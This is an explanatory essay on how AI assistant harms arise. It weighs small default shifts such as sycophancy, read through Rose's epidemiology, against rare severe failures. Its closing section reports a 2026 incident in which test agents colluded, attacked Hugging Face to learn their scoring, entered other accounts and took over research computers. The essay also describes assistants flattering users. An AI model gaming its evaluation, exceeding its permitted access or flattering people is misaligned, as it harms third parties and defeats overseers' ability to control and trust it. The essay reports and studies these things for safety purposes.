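# Small behavioral shifts in widely used AI assistants compared with rare severe failures

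## The two kinds of failure and the terms needed to compare them

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. They answer questions, write and edit text, and increasingly carry out tasks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants by their ability to plan and execute sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. More than 70% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025 was unrelated to work, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

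An AI assistant can harm people through a rare, severe failure or through a slight change in its usual behavior, which reaches all its users at about the same time. Developers have to weigh these harms against each other whenever they decide what to test, what to fix and whether to release a new version. The comparison is difficult because a severe failure has identifiable victims and a known date, while people notice a slight change only if they look for a difference in average behavior.

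### How an assistant gets its disposition

A model's disposition is its stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many conversations. Examples include how readily it agrees with users, how often it suggests seeing a doctor, and how quickly it refuses a request. Sycophancy is a disposition to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts warrant. The software picks each word partly at random, from probabilities that the model computes, so the same question can get two different answers. One conversation therefore reveals little about a disposition, which is a matter of how often the model responds in a certain way.

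Developers build a model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a text in almost any voice, rude or deferential, but has no settled manner. Post-training gives it one, usually starting with further training on sample conversations that contain the sort of replies the developers want. Then people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer the judges would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

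This process can produce a disposition that nobody wanted. If judges pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 52 times in 100, the reward model learns to score flattery slightly higher, and training over many answers can turn that small difference into a habit of flattering.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company teaches its models to apply the Model Spec, its published statement of how they should behave, using signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. Users click within seconds of reading a reply, long before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 and blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Developers can also change a model's manner more quickly, without retraining, by editing the system prompt, a standing instruction that the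 company places before every conversation.

One update reaches everybody because all the company's servers run identical copies of the model's finished weights. Once the company replaces those copies, every new conversation uses the new weights. Human advisers change independently. If one doctor becomes a little too reassuring, other doctors' patients notice nothing, and across the profession some doctors become more reassuring while others become less so. When a single model shifts, there is no opposite shift elsewhere to offset it.

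The uniformity is limited because companies offer several models at once, often release updates in stages, and let users write their own instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that one default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of default personalities. Still, people who never open the settings get the default, and different personalities may use the same weights.

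### An example of each

Both of these cases are fictional. An update makes an assistant slightly more agreeable. Before the update, of every 100 users who described a symptom that had lasted for weeks and added that it was probably nothing, the assistant agreed with 30. Now it agrees with 31, and a few people put off seeing a doctor. No single reply looks unusual, because the assistant gave similar replies before the update, and no user can tell whether theirs was the extra one.

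In the other case, a large hospital group uses an assistant to maintain its pharmacy records. While merging duplicate files, the assistant overwrites the allergy warnings of several thousand patients, and 50 of them die before the staff trace the fault. Investigators can identify when it happened, which step failed and who died. A severe incident is a single failure, or one connected chain of failures, that causes grave harm, so this counts as one incident despite its many victims.

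### The statistical terms

We can picture an assistant's replies as grains in a long hill of sand, with more sycophantic replies further to the right. Most grains pile up in the middle, and a few lie far out on either side.

The mean, or average, is the point where the hill would balance. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the grains spread around that point, so a low, broad hill has a larger SD than a steep, narrow one. If the hill has the symmetrical bell shape called a normal distribution, about two thirds of the sand lies within one SD of the mean and about 95% within two. These percentages don't hold for lopsided hills, which are common in real data.

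If replies are scored by how dangerous they are, the threshold is the score above which reviewers would call a reply dangerous, and the tail is the part of the distribution above that threshold. If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, the tail contains about 2.3% of replies. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that show some feature in a given period, such as the share of last week's replies that scored above the threshold.

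A shift moves the whole distribution of responses. If an update raises the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the distribution looks much the same as before, but some responses that were below the threshold are now above it. A shift of this sort would produce the one extra agreement in 100 from the first example.

The pharmacy failure fits this picture badly. Overwriting a file is not an extreme degree of agreeableness, and it may share no cause with the everyday replies, so it is better treated as part of a separate distribution. Some severe incidents do belong to the tail of a familiar disposition, such as when an assistant goes along with a user's plan to stop taking a vital medicine. How many belong there matters a great deal, because making the assistant less agreeable overall can only prevent failures that come from its agreeableness.

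Expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size and summed over everyone exposed, puts both kinds of failure on one scale. Take days of healthy life as the unit, and suppose that 50 million users a year have the conversation about the lasting symptom. One extra agreement per 100 conversations produces 500,000 extra reassurances. If one in 100 of the people who receive them delays a visit that mattered, and loses ten healthy days on average as a result, then 5,000 people lose a total of 50,000 days a year. The pharmacy failure kills 50 people, each of whom loses perhaps 10,000 days, or about 27 years, for a total of 500,000 days. If the chance of such a failure in a given year is one in ten, its expected harm is also 50,000 days a year.

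The two figures match because the inputs were chosen to make them match, and each depends heavily on an input that is hard to estimate. The first depends on the share of people who delay a visit, which a developer who reads only the assistant's replies cannot observe. If that share is one in 1,000, the harm drops to 5,000 days. The second depends on the yearly probability of something that may never have happened before. At one in 1,000 the expected harm is 500 days, and a short record without accidents fits that probability about as well as it fits one in 50. The arithmetic also treats ten days lost by each of 5,000 people as equal to decades lost by each of five, a moral assumption that data cannot settle.

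### Replies and users have separate distributions

So far we have considered a distribution of individual replies. We could also consider a distribution of users, ranked by their risk of coming to harm over the next year. The two are easy to confuse because writers use the words "average" and "tail" for both.

The right-hand tail of the distribution of replies contains the assistant's worst answers, and the same tail of the distribution of users contains the people in most danger, whether from illness, isolation, debt or anything else. Harm depends on which reply reaches which person, which neither distribution alone shows. An appalling answer may go to someone who laughs at it and closes the window, while a mildly agreeable one, well inside the ordinary range, may go to someone in a manic episode who has asked whether to spend their savings tonight.

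An update directly shifts the distribution of a model's replies. It shifts the distribution of risk among users only as far as conversations change what people believe and do, and the two shifts may differ in size. A shift of half an SD in how often a model agrees could raise users' risk by a hundredth of an SD, or not at all. Anyone who infers a change in a population from a measured change in a model has to supply evidence linking the two.

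Users also differ in which replies they receive and how many. People who bring a false belief to an assistant give it more chances to agree with that belief, and people who write more receive more replies of every kind. Exposure also grows with time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. If the people at highest risk also talk to the assistant most, its effect on them will be larger than its average effect across all users.

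Most testing covers only an assistant's replies. Gabriel and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap" because existing methods focus on the model and are less sensitive to ways an assistant can fall short once people and institutions use it.

### What one in a million means in late 2026

OpenAI says ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reported from a company briefing in early December that it has more than 100 million paid subscriptions. ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and 500 million at the time of the GPT-4o statement, so an update reaching the same share of users would now reach more than twice as many people as it would have then. Google's Gemini app has 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net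 income* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, makes clear that this is a monthly count, which includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses. Many people use both products, so the totals should not be added together.

The ChatGPT figure probably overstates the number of distinct people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers, according to which the count uses accounts for people who log in and browser cookies for those who do not. Someone who has two accounts, or who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in, can be counted twice. No reliable public estimate of the overlap exists. Even if a fifth were duplicates, 960 million people would remain, and the sums below would keep their order of magnitude.

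A rate of "one in a million" is meaningless without a unit, such as messages or users. The most recent official message count that is easy to find is from mid-2025. According to United Nations University's summary, about 700 million weekly users were then sending roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 messages per user per week. If people still write at that pace, 1.2 billion users send about 30 billion messages a week.

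| One in a million of | Weekly volume | Cases per week |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, late 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1,200 |
| Messages, at the mid-2025 count | 17.5 billion | 17,500 |
| Messages, scaled up to 1.2 billion users | 30 billion | 30,000 |

The same phrase can therefore mean 1,200 cases a week or 30,000. At the message rate, someone who sends 1,300 messages a year has about a one in 770 chance of meeting such a failure that year, but across all users this comes to more than 1.5 million cases a year. Many severe failures, though, can only happen in special settings. The pharmacy error can only happen when an assistant has access to hospital records, so its rate should be calculated over tasks of that kind, without the billions of requests for recipes and cover letters.

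At the same volume, an update that makes one message in 100 slightly worse affects 300 million messages a week, 10,000 times as many as a failure that occurs in one message in a million. The rare failure matches it in expected harm only if each case is 10,000 times as bad. A death is easily that much worse than a moment of undeserved praise, but not obviously that much worse than a bad decision about a marriage or a mortgage. Nobody yet knows how often slightly worse messages lead to decisions like those.

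### Three positions

One position is that developers should above all keep the model's ordinary disposition right. It builds on the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's argument that a small change in a population's average can prevent more harm than treating its extreme cases. A second position is that developers should guard against severe incidents first, because some of these can't be repaired and one may outweigh any number of small harms. A third is that they should find and protect the users whom a given reply is most likely to hurt, and worry less about its effect on everyone else.

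The disagreement is about how much rare, extreme behavior changes when average behavior changes, whether small effects on users last and add up, whether many small harms can outweigh a few grave ones, and how much effort it takes to detect each kind of failure before a release.

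## The case for changing the average

The case for putting a model's ordinary disposition first rests largely on *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, a 1985 paper by Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Rose wrote about blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, so it takes some work to see which parts of his argument apply to assistants.

### The causes of cases and the causes of incidence

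Doctors learn to ask why this patient got this disease at this time, and Rose encouraged his students to ask it. But he thought medical research had become so absorbed in that question that it neglected to ask why some populations have much more of a disease than others. He distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and a neighbor doesn't, from the causes of incidence, which explain why a whole population has many new cases or few. The two sets of causes may be entirely different.

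His main example was the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two populations, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. The spread within each group was proportionately about the same, and Rose supposed that the reasons for it were similar too, mainly genetic. But the whole London distribution was higher, so high blood pressure was common there and absent among the nomads. A researcher could explain every difference between one civil servant and the next without learning why high blood pressure was so common among them, because whatever had raised the average had acted on all of them.

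Cholesterol levels in eastern Finland and Japan differed so much that the two distributions barely overlapped. A study within either country might have explained why some men had higher cholesterol than their neighbors, but Rose thought that explaining why Finland had so much heart disease required looking at what Finns in general ate. Researchers had found it almost impossible to connect a person's diet with his cholesterol within a single country, and the connection became clear only when they compared countries.

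Such comparisons can mislead because Finland and Japan differ in many ways besides diet, and a pattern that holds between populations may not hold for the individuals within them. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, the epidemiologist Marmot acknowledges that researchers traditionally distrust these comparisons, but argues that comparing populations may be the main method left where everyone in a population has had the same exposure.

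### An exposure that everyone shares

The usual methods of finding causes compare people who differ. In a case-control study, researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In a cohort study, they follow people with different habits and see who falls ill. Neither method can detect the effect of a habit that everyone shares. Rose asked his readers to suppose that everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Smoking would not explain why some people got lung cancer and others didn't. Researchers would find only differences in inherited susceptibility and conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

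Rose also gave a real example from Scotland, where everyone drinks soft water. The softness of a Scottish town's water had no visible relation to its death rate from heart and circulatory disease. Across the whole United Kingdom, where the water varies much more, towns with softer water had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match). Rose called the harm from soft water only possible, and a correlation between towns cannot prove it. But a researcher who had only the Scottish figures would have had no reason to suspect the water.

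Even when an exposure does vary, it may explain little about which individuals fall ill. Marmot reports that in a long-running study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together accounted for only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, since most smokers never die of it. Yet 95% of those who did die of it were smokers, so without smoking there would have been hardly any lung cancer deaths.

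### Where the cases come from

Rose argued that prevention should follow the same division. The high-risk strategy identifies and protects the people most likely to fall ill, while the population strategy aims to lower everyone's risk. He showed the limits of the high-risk strategy with figures on Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. Applied to 100,000 births, his figures give roughly these results.

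| Mother's age | Risk for each birth | Births | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 1 in 1,400 | 78,000 | 55 |
| 30–34 | 1 in 770 | 16,000 | 21 |
| 35–39 | 1 in 270 | 5,000 | 19 |
| 40–44 | 1 in 76 | 950 | 12 |
| 45 and over | 1 in 29 | 50 | 2 |

A mother aged 45 or over is about 50 times as likely as a mother under 30 to have a baby with Down syndrome. But mothers under 30 have so many more babies that they account for about half of all cases. A program that reached only mothers aged 40 or over would miss 87% of cases even if it worked perfectly. Rose concluded more generally that many people at a small risk can produce more cases than a few people at a large risk.

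These figures alone don't justify a population strategy, because mothers under 30 already have the lowest risk. Such a strategy needs a risk factor that can be changed for everyone, such as blood pressure. Rose used data from the Framingham study, which had followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades, to calculate that lowering the whole distribution of blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury (mm Hg) would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Much of that reduction would be among people whose blood pressure was only moderately raised and whom no doctor would have treated.

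People tend to remember this figure, but it needs two qualifications. A fall of 10 mm Hg is a sizable shift, roughly half a standard deviation among middle-aged men. Rose also had to assume that people whose pressure falls take on the lower risk of people whose pressure had always been low. Later evidence has mostly supported him. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* cites Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats, Finland's halving of the salt in processed foods, and smoke-free laws in several countries as evidence that population-wide measures work. In 1990 Rose and his colleague Simon Day studied how closely the number of extreme cases follows the average.

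Doctors are also poor at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project that Rose described, the 2% of men who looked worst at the start, with both risk factors and early signs of disease, had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years, but 88% of the attacks happened to other men. Rose, whose own risk factors were low, realized that heart disease was the most common cause of death even for men like him.

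A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Rose called this awkward consequence of the population strategy the prevention paradox. Suppose a measure cuts a yearly risk from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Among a million participants, it prevents 1,000 cases a year, but 999 of every 1,000 participants would have fared the same without it, and no participant can tell whether they were the one who benefited. Rose gave immunization and seat belts as examples.

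### The same argument for assistants

A model's default disposition is closer to Rose's imaginary world of universal smoking than any national diet is. Finns ate different amounts of butter, but people who open the same assistant on the same day mostly talk to identical weights under the same standing instructions. Users seldom change the default. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, only 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one of OpenAI's reasoning models on a given day, according to figures from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Free accounts had limited access to those models, so the figures partly reflect what OpenAI offered, but the great majority of paying users also kept the default.

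Comparing users of an AI assistant can miss an update's effect if they all have the same version. For example, an update might add one percentage point to everyone's chance of putting off a visit to the doctor. The share who delay would rise from 10% to 11% among people with flexible jobs, and from 30% to 31% among people who would lose a day's pay. A researcher who compared users who delayed after the update with those who went would find, correctly, that those who delayed more often stood to lose pay. But the researcher would not identify the update as a cause, because both groups had it. Detecting the extra point would require a comparison with people who used the earlier version.

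Investigators of individual tragedies face the same difficulty. If a conversation ends in disaster, they look closely at the user and may well find illness or isolation that set this person apart. These are causes of the case and good reasons to protect vulnerable users. But if the assistant's readiness to agree also contributed, it will look unremarkable, because the assistant agreed just as readily with millions of people who came to no harm.

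Researchers can compare people who use AI assistants all day with people who never do. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) explains why such comparisons mislead. Adolescents who are prone to depression may seek out a chatbot for support, so if heavy use and depression are linked, either could be causing the other. Companies' logs contain only users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking using data only on cigarette buyers. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that they analyze, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% could serve as a comparison group, but daily use was far more common among college graduates, whose health differs for many other reasons. No nationally representative survey yet links people's AI use to their health outcomes.

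Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, the concentration of a pollutant in shared air, and personal exposure, the amount a given person takes in. In their scheme, ambient AI exposure includes the algorithms that rank news or sort patients in an emergency department, which affect people who never chose to use them. Talking to a chatbot is personal exposure. An assistant's disposition has features of both, because users decide how much they talk to it, while the company decides what it is like. The researchers concede that real exposures may not fit neatly into either category. They also observe that a single model update can alter the exposure of millions of people, wherever they live, which is the point that matters for Rose's argument.

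Developers also have an advantage that Rose's doctors lacked. A doctor who wants a nation to eat less salt has to persuade millions of people, each of whom must make an effort and may look odd to friends. Finland changed the food instead. A developer can similarly change an assistant's default behavior once, without asking users for any effort. The decision may look trivial to the people who make it. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Altman said that he lost sleep over "very small decisions" about a model's behavior because they probably affected hundreds of millions of people.

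### Updates as natural experiments

Rose told researchers to look for the causes of incidence in differences between populations, or in changes within one population over time. Assistants provide many changes over time. Parikh and colleagues propose treating changes of version and policy as natural experiments, in which researchers compare what happened before and after an exposure changed on a known date for reasons outside their control.

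Even unannounced changes can show up this way. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 40 actions by American presidents and 15 imaginary reforms, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. He used the same pages as ordinary customers. The scores were mostly stable, but three times the service behind an unchanged name seems to have changed. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 scored 8% of the presidential actions as having no material effect at one setting and 14% at another, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself revealed the change.

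The French company Mistral's assistant fell overnight from about 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale of stated confidence, and stayed there. Customers would have seen little more than a renamed menu option. Mistral moved accounts to the new system in phases, so for a while two customers asking on the same day could have had different systems. Staged releases like this give researchers a useful comparison, though only the company knows who has which version. Vasilyev measured only the replies, so his results don't show whether the changes affected the people who read them.

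In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring effects on people. They analyzed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began rising steadily almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers then ran a monitoring method over the posts in chronological order and found that it would have raised an alarm by October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update.

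The timing is suggestive, but Dai and colleagues do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. OpenAI introduced a memory feature and a new voice mode at around the same time, and these may also have contributed. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the public, and they write about what they think is worth posting. Attachment is also not necessarily harmful, and some of these posts describe real help in a bad time.

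An interrupted time series can strengthen a before-and-after comparison. Researchers estimate the trend before the change, project it forward, and measure how far later figures depart from it in level or slope. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applied this method to a Reddit community for people with AI partners, using the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as the break. Anything else that happened that week can still distort the result. A developer could avoid this problem, though outsiders can't, by keeping a random group of users, known as a holdout group, on the old version for a while.

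### Where the analogy is weak

Rose's exposures had a better and a worse direction, since lower cholesterol and less smoke are improvements for most people in a rich country. Parikh and colleagues warn that AI can help as well as harm, and that its effects may not rise steadily with the dose, since moderate use might do good and extreme use harm. If so, a shift in the average helps some people and hurts others. For example, an assistant that agrees less often will help a man who thinks his chest pain is nothing but hurt a woman who rightly suspects that her doctor has missed something. Developers can avoid part of this problem by measuring agreement with false or dangerous claims and trying to lower only that, because less of it is better, while agreeableness in general has no correct direction.

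Unlike water, assistants also adapt to the person they are talking to. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could measure as politically neutral on average while telling users on both the left and the right that they are correct. They think it is hard to predict whether widespread use of a few models will make people's opinions more alike or harden the ones they already hold. For a developer, this is more an objection to crude averages than to Rose. Siding with the user is itself a disposition that all users encounter, and testers can measure it by putting the same question to the model in the voices of people who disagree with each other.

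Changing the default may also do little about the circumstances that put people at risk. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, discuss apps that use generative AI to tailor health advice. Such an app can tell a drinker that alcohol is sold all over the neighborhood, but it can't change that. They also cite earlier arguments that measures aimed at everyone can widen inequalities, because people who are already well off can more easily use them to improve their health. Better replies might likewise do most for users who have the means to act on them.

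Assistants also change quickly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other default except the original model. OpenAI altered it several times during that period. Heart disease, by contrast, develops over decades of much the same diet. No single version of an assistant would last long enough to cause a harm that needed ten years of constant exposure, though a habit such as flattery could persist across many versions if the same training methods kept producing it.

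The biggest gap is that assistants have no equivalent of the Down's syndrome table, because no published figures show how much of the serious harm falls on high-risk users. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares the two strategies against smoking, notes that the high-risk strategy can be more efficient when many cases arise within the high-risk group. If 90% of the serious harm from a flattering assistant fell on 1% of its users, and developers could identify them, Rose's own reasoning would favor starting with them. If most of it fell on people who seemed at no special risk, protecting the 1% would leave most of the harm in place.

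### Rose's reservations and the clofibrate trial

Rose listed four drawbacks of the population strategy. Each person gains little, and people therefore have little reason to take part. Doctors also get discouraged, because those who began advising patients against smoking found that only 5 or 10% of them stopped, and nobody thanks a doctor for preventing a heart attack. Finally, even a small risk can outweigh the small expected benefit to each person.

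Unlike a doctor, a developer can make the change without people's cooperation, but its users still have to tolerate it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* recounts. Dai and colleagues found that at least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 on the forum that week involved emotional support or attachment, although only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concern such things. Users immediately notice the loss of a manner they liked, but they can't see a slightly lower chance of bad advice. Like Rose's doctors, the staff who make such a change can't point to anyone they have helped.

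Rose worried more about the risk of doing harm, and his example was clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978) reported a trial of 15,745 healthy men in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague. Of those with cholesterol in the top third, a random half took clofibrate for years and the rest took identical capsules of olive oil. A further group with low cholesterol also took olive oil. Neither the men nor the investigators knew who was taking what.

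After an average of 5.3 years, cholesterol had fallen by about 9% in the treated men, and they had 20% less heart disease than the men with high cholesterol who took olive oil. The reduction was entirely in nonfatal heart attacks. But 77 of the treated men died of causes other than accidents and cardiovascular disease, against 47 in the comparison group. Oliver and colleagues concluded that doctors should not use the drug for prevention in the general population.

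The researchers never found out exactly what had gone wrong. A follow-up report, *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980), found 25% more deaths in the treated group than in the control group over 9.6 years, with no single disease explaining the difference. The gap then stopped growing. *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) reported that the excess was 70 deaths, or 11%, by the end of 1982.

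Rose put the drug's rate of fatal complications at only about one in 1,000 a year. With roughly 5,000 men on the drug for 5.3 years, that is about 27 deaths, close to the difference of 30 that the trial found. A trial a tenth of the size would have had about three, too few to distinguish from chance. If the investigators had counted only heart attacks, they would have declared the drug a success. A developer who corrects a disposition and then checks only whether that disposition has improved could miss harm elsewhere in the same way.

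Rose distinguished between removing an abnormal exposure, such as cigarette smoke, and adding something new, such as a drug. He thought removal could be presumed fairly safe, but that people who propose an addition must show that it is safe. OpenAI removed an exposure when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer that trained a model to recommend a doctor in every conversation about health would be adding one, which might lead to needless appointments or discourage people from asking about their health. The distinction is harder to draw for assistants than for bodies, because assistants have no natural state to return to. The previous version is the closest equivalent, but it may have faults of its own.

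Rose still did not want to choose between the strategies. He expected many diseases to need both for a long time and thought the two seldom had to compete, but he wanted to address the causes of incidence first. He saw protecting people at high risk as a stopgap, necessary while the underlying causes were unknown or could not be controlled. A developer can likewise make a model less flattering and also train it to respond carefully to a user in crisis. The two efforts compete when they need the same testers and the same weeks before a release. Rose's order of priority applies only to harms that share a cause with the model's average behavior, so it does not cover failures like the overwritten allergy warnings.

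## The case for putting rare severe failures first

People who would put severe incidents first begin with the failures that Rose's reasoning leaves out, those that have little to do with a model's average behavior. They accept that a small fault in an assistant's behavior does some harm, but argue that with so many users, somebody will notice it and the company can restore the old weights, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made its model too flattering. Nobody can recall stolen data once it has circulated, and a pathogen keeps spreading after a company has fixed the model that helped someone make it.

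People who put rare severe failures first expect a few events to cause most of the total harm. If they are right, a developer could correct every small fault, fail to prevent one large event, and still prevent very little of the harm. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines this in the philosopher Toby Ord's words as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes human extinction and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Survivors of most accidents can investigate and do better next time, but an existential catastrophe may leave nobody with the power to do so.

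### The break-even condition

How likely does a catastrophe have to be before it matters as much as a slight fault that reaches everyone? Suppose an assistant has N users, and an update adds q to each user's chance of dying in a given year. The expected number of extra deaths is N × q. Suppose also that each year there is a probability p of a single event that kills D people, which gives p × D expected deaths. The two are equal when

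p × D = N × q, or p = (N × q) / D.

With a billion users and an added risk of one in a million, the update causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. An event that would kill a million people matches it if its yearly probability is one in a thousand. Events of other sizes match it at these rates:

| Deaths in one event | Rate that gives 1,000 expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 events a year |
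| 1,000 | 1 event a year |
| 10,000 | 1 chance in 10 each year |
| 1 million | 1 chance in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 chance in 100,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 chance in 8 million |

The fictional pharmacy failure, with its 50 deaths, would have to happen 20 times a year to match the update. So the calculation gives priority to severe incidents only when their harm is large enough to make up for their low probability. For human extinction, at the bottom of the table, no developer can show that its models' yearly chance of causing it is below one in 8 million, so anyone who enters it into the formula can make it outweigh almost any ordinary fault. One sensible precaution is to ask for a specific account of how the catastrophe would happen before giving it a probability.

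The formula can also account for the argument that companies can undo small faults. If the developer withdraws the update after a month, expected deaths fall from 1,000 to about 83, the same as from a one-in-12,000 chance of an event that kills a million people. Quick correction therefore strengthens the case for working on catastrophes.

But someone has to notice a fault before it can be fixed. Users could see the flattery of April 2025 in the replies, but a deadly fault might be much harder to notice. If 7 million of the billion users would have died that year anyway, the total would typically vary by about 2,600 in either direction by chance, so 1,000 extra deaths would not stand out. If the update went unnoticed and stayed in place for five years, it would cause 5,000 expected deaths.

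To decide how to spend the next month, a developer also needs to know how much the same work would reduce each risk. Halving the probability of the million-death event would prevent 500 expected deaths a year, while cutting the update's added risk by a tenth would prevent 100. If the same month's work could remove the added risk entirely, it would prevent 1,000, and the update should come first. The choice depends partly on how much work it takes to test for rare events. The formula also gives a thousand scattered deaths the same weight as a thousand deaths together.

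### Why past averages mislead

The update and the million-death event have the same expected harm, but their yearly death tolls would be very different. If the users' deaths are independent, the update will cause between about 940 and 1,060 deaths in 95% of years. The event will cause no deaths in 999 years out of 1,000 and a million in the other.

No ten-year record would give an estimate close to the event's true figure of 1,000 deaths a year. There is a 99% chance that the record would show no deaths. If the event did happen in those ten years, the record would show an average of 100,000 deaths a year, a hundred times too many.

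Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since the richest person in a crowd may own more than everyone else put together. Human height has a light tail, so even the tallest person adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height.

An invented example shows how far this can distort an average. Suppose every incident of some kind kills at least one person, and the probability that it kills more than x people is 1 divided by x to the power 1.1. An incident ten times as large is about 12.6 times as rare. The median incident kills about two people, but the mean is 11. Half of that mean comes from incidents with more than 1,024 deaths, and only one incident in 2,048 is that large. A developer who studied 100 incidents would have about a 95% chance of seeing none that large. Across records with none, the average would be about 5.5 deaths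 per incident, half the true mean.

If the power were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite, and the observed average would tend to keep rising as the record grew longer. Real losses can't be infinite because the world has a limited population, but the average could still take too long to settle to be useful.

Nobody has seen enough severe AI incidents to say whether their losses are heavy-tailed. The best reason to suspect a heavy tail is that some damage spreads, so a large incident can easily become larger. Bales suggests that AI might make fewer mistakes than people and still cause bigger accidents if it supports connected systems in which one failure can bring down everything. By contrast, bad advice about a symptom mostly harms the person who asked and perhaps their family. The argument from heavy tails is therefore stronger for assistants that can act on other computer systems or help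 someone build a weapon than for ordinary conversation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how quickly a failure can spread among AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have, to measure their full abilities. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access.

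METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main exchange began on July 8, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By July 13, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

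The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They expected the scoring software to also check how they had got those answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

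Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on July 20. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services. Separately, agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

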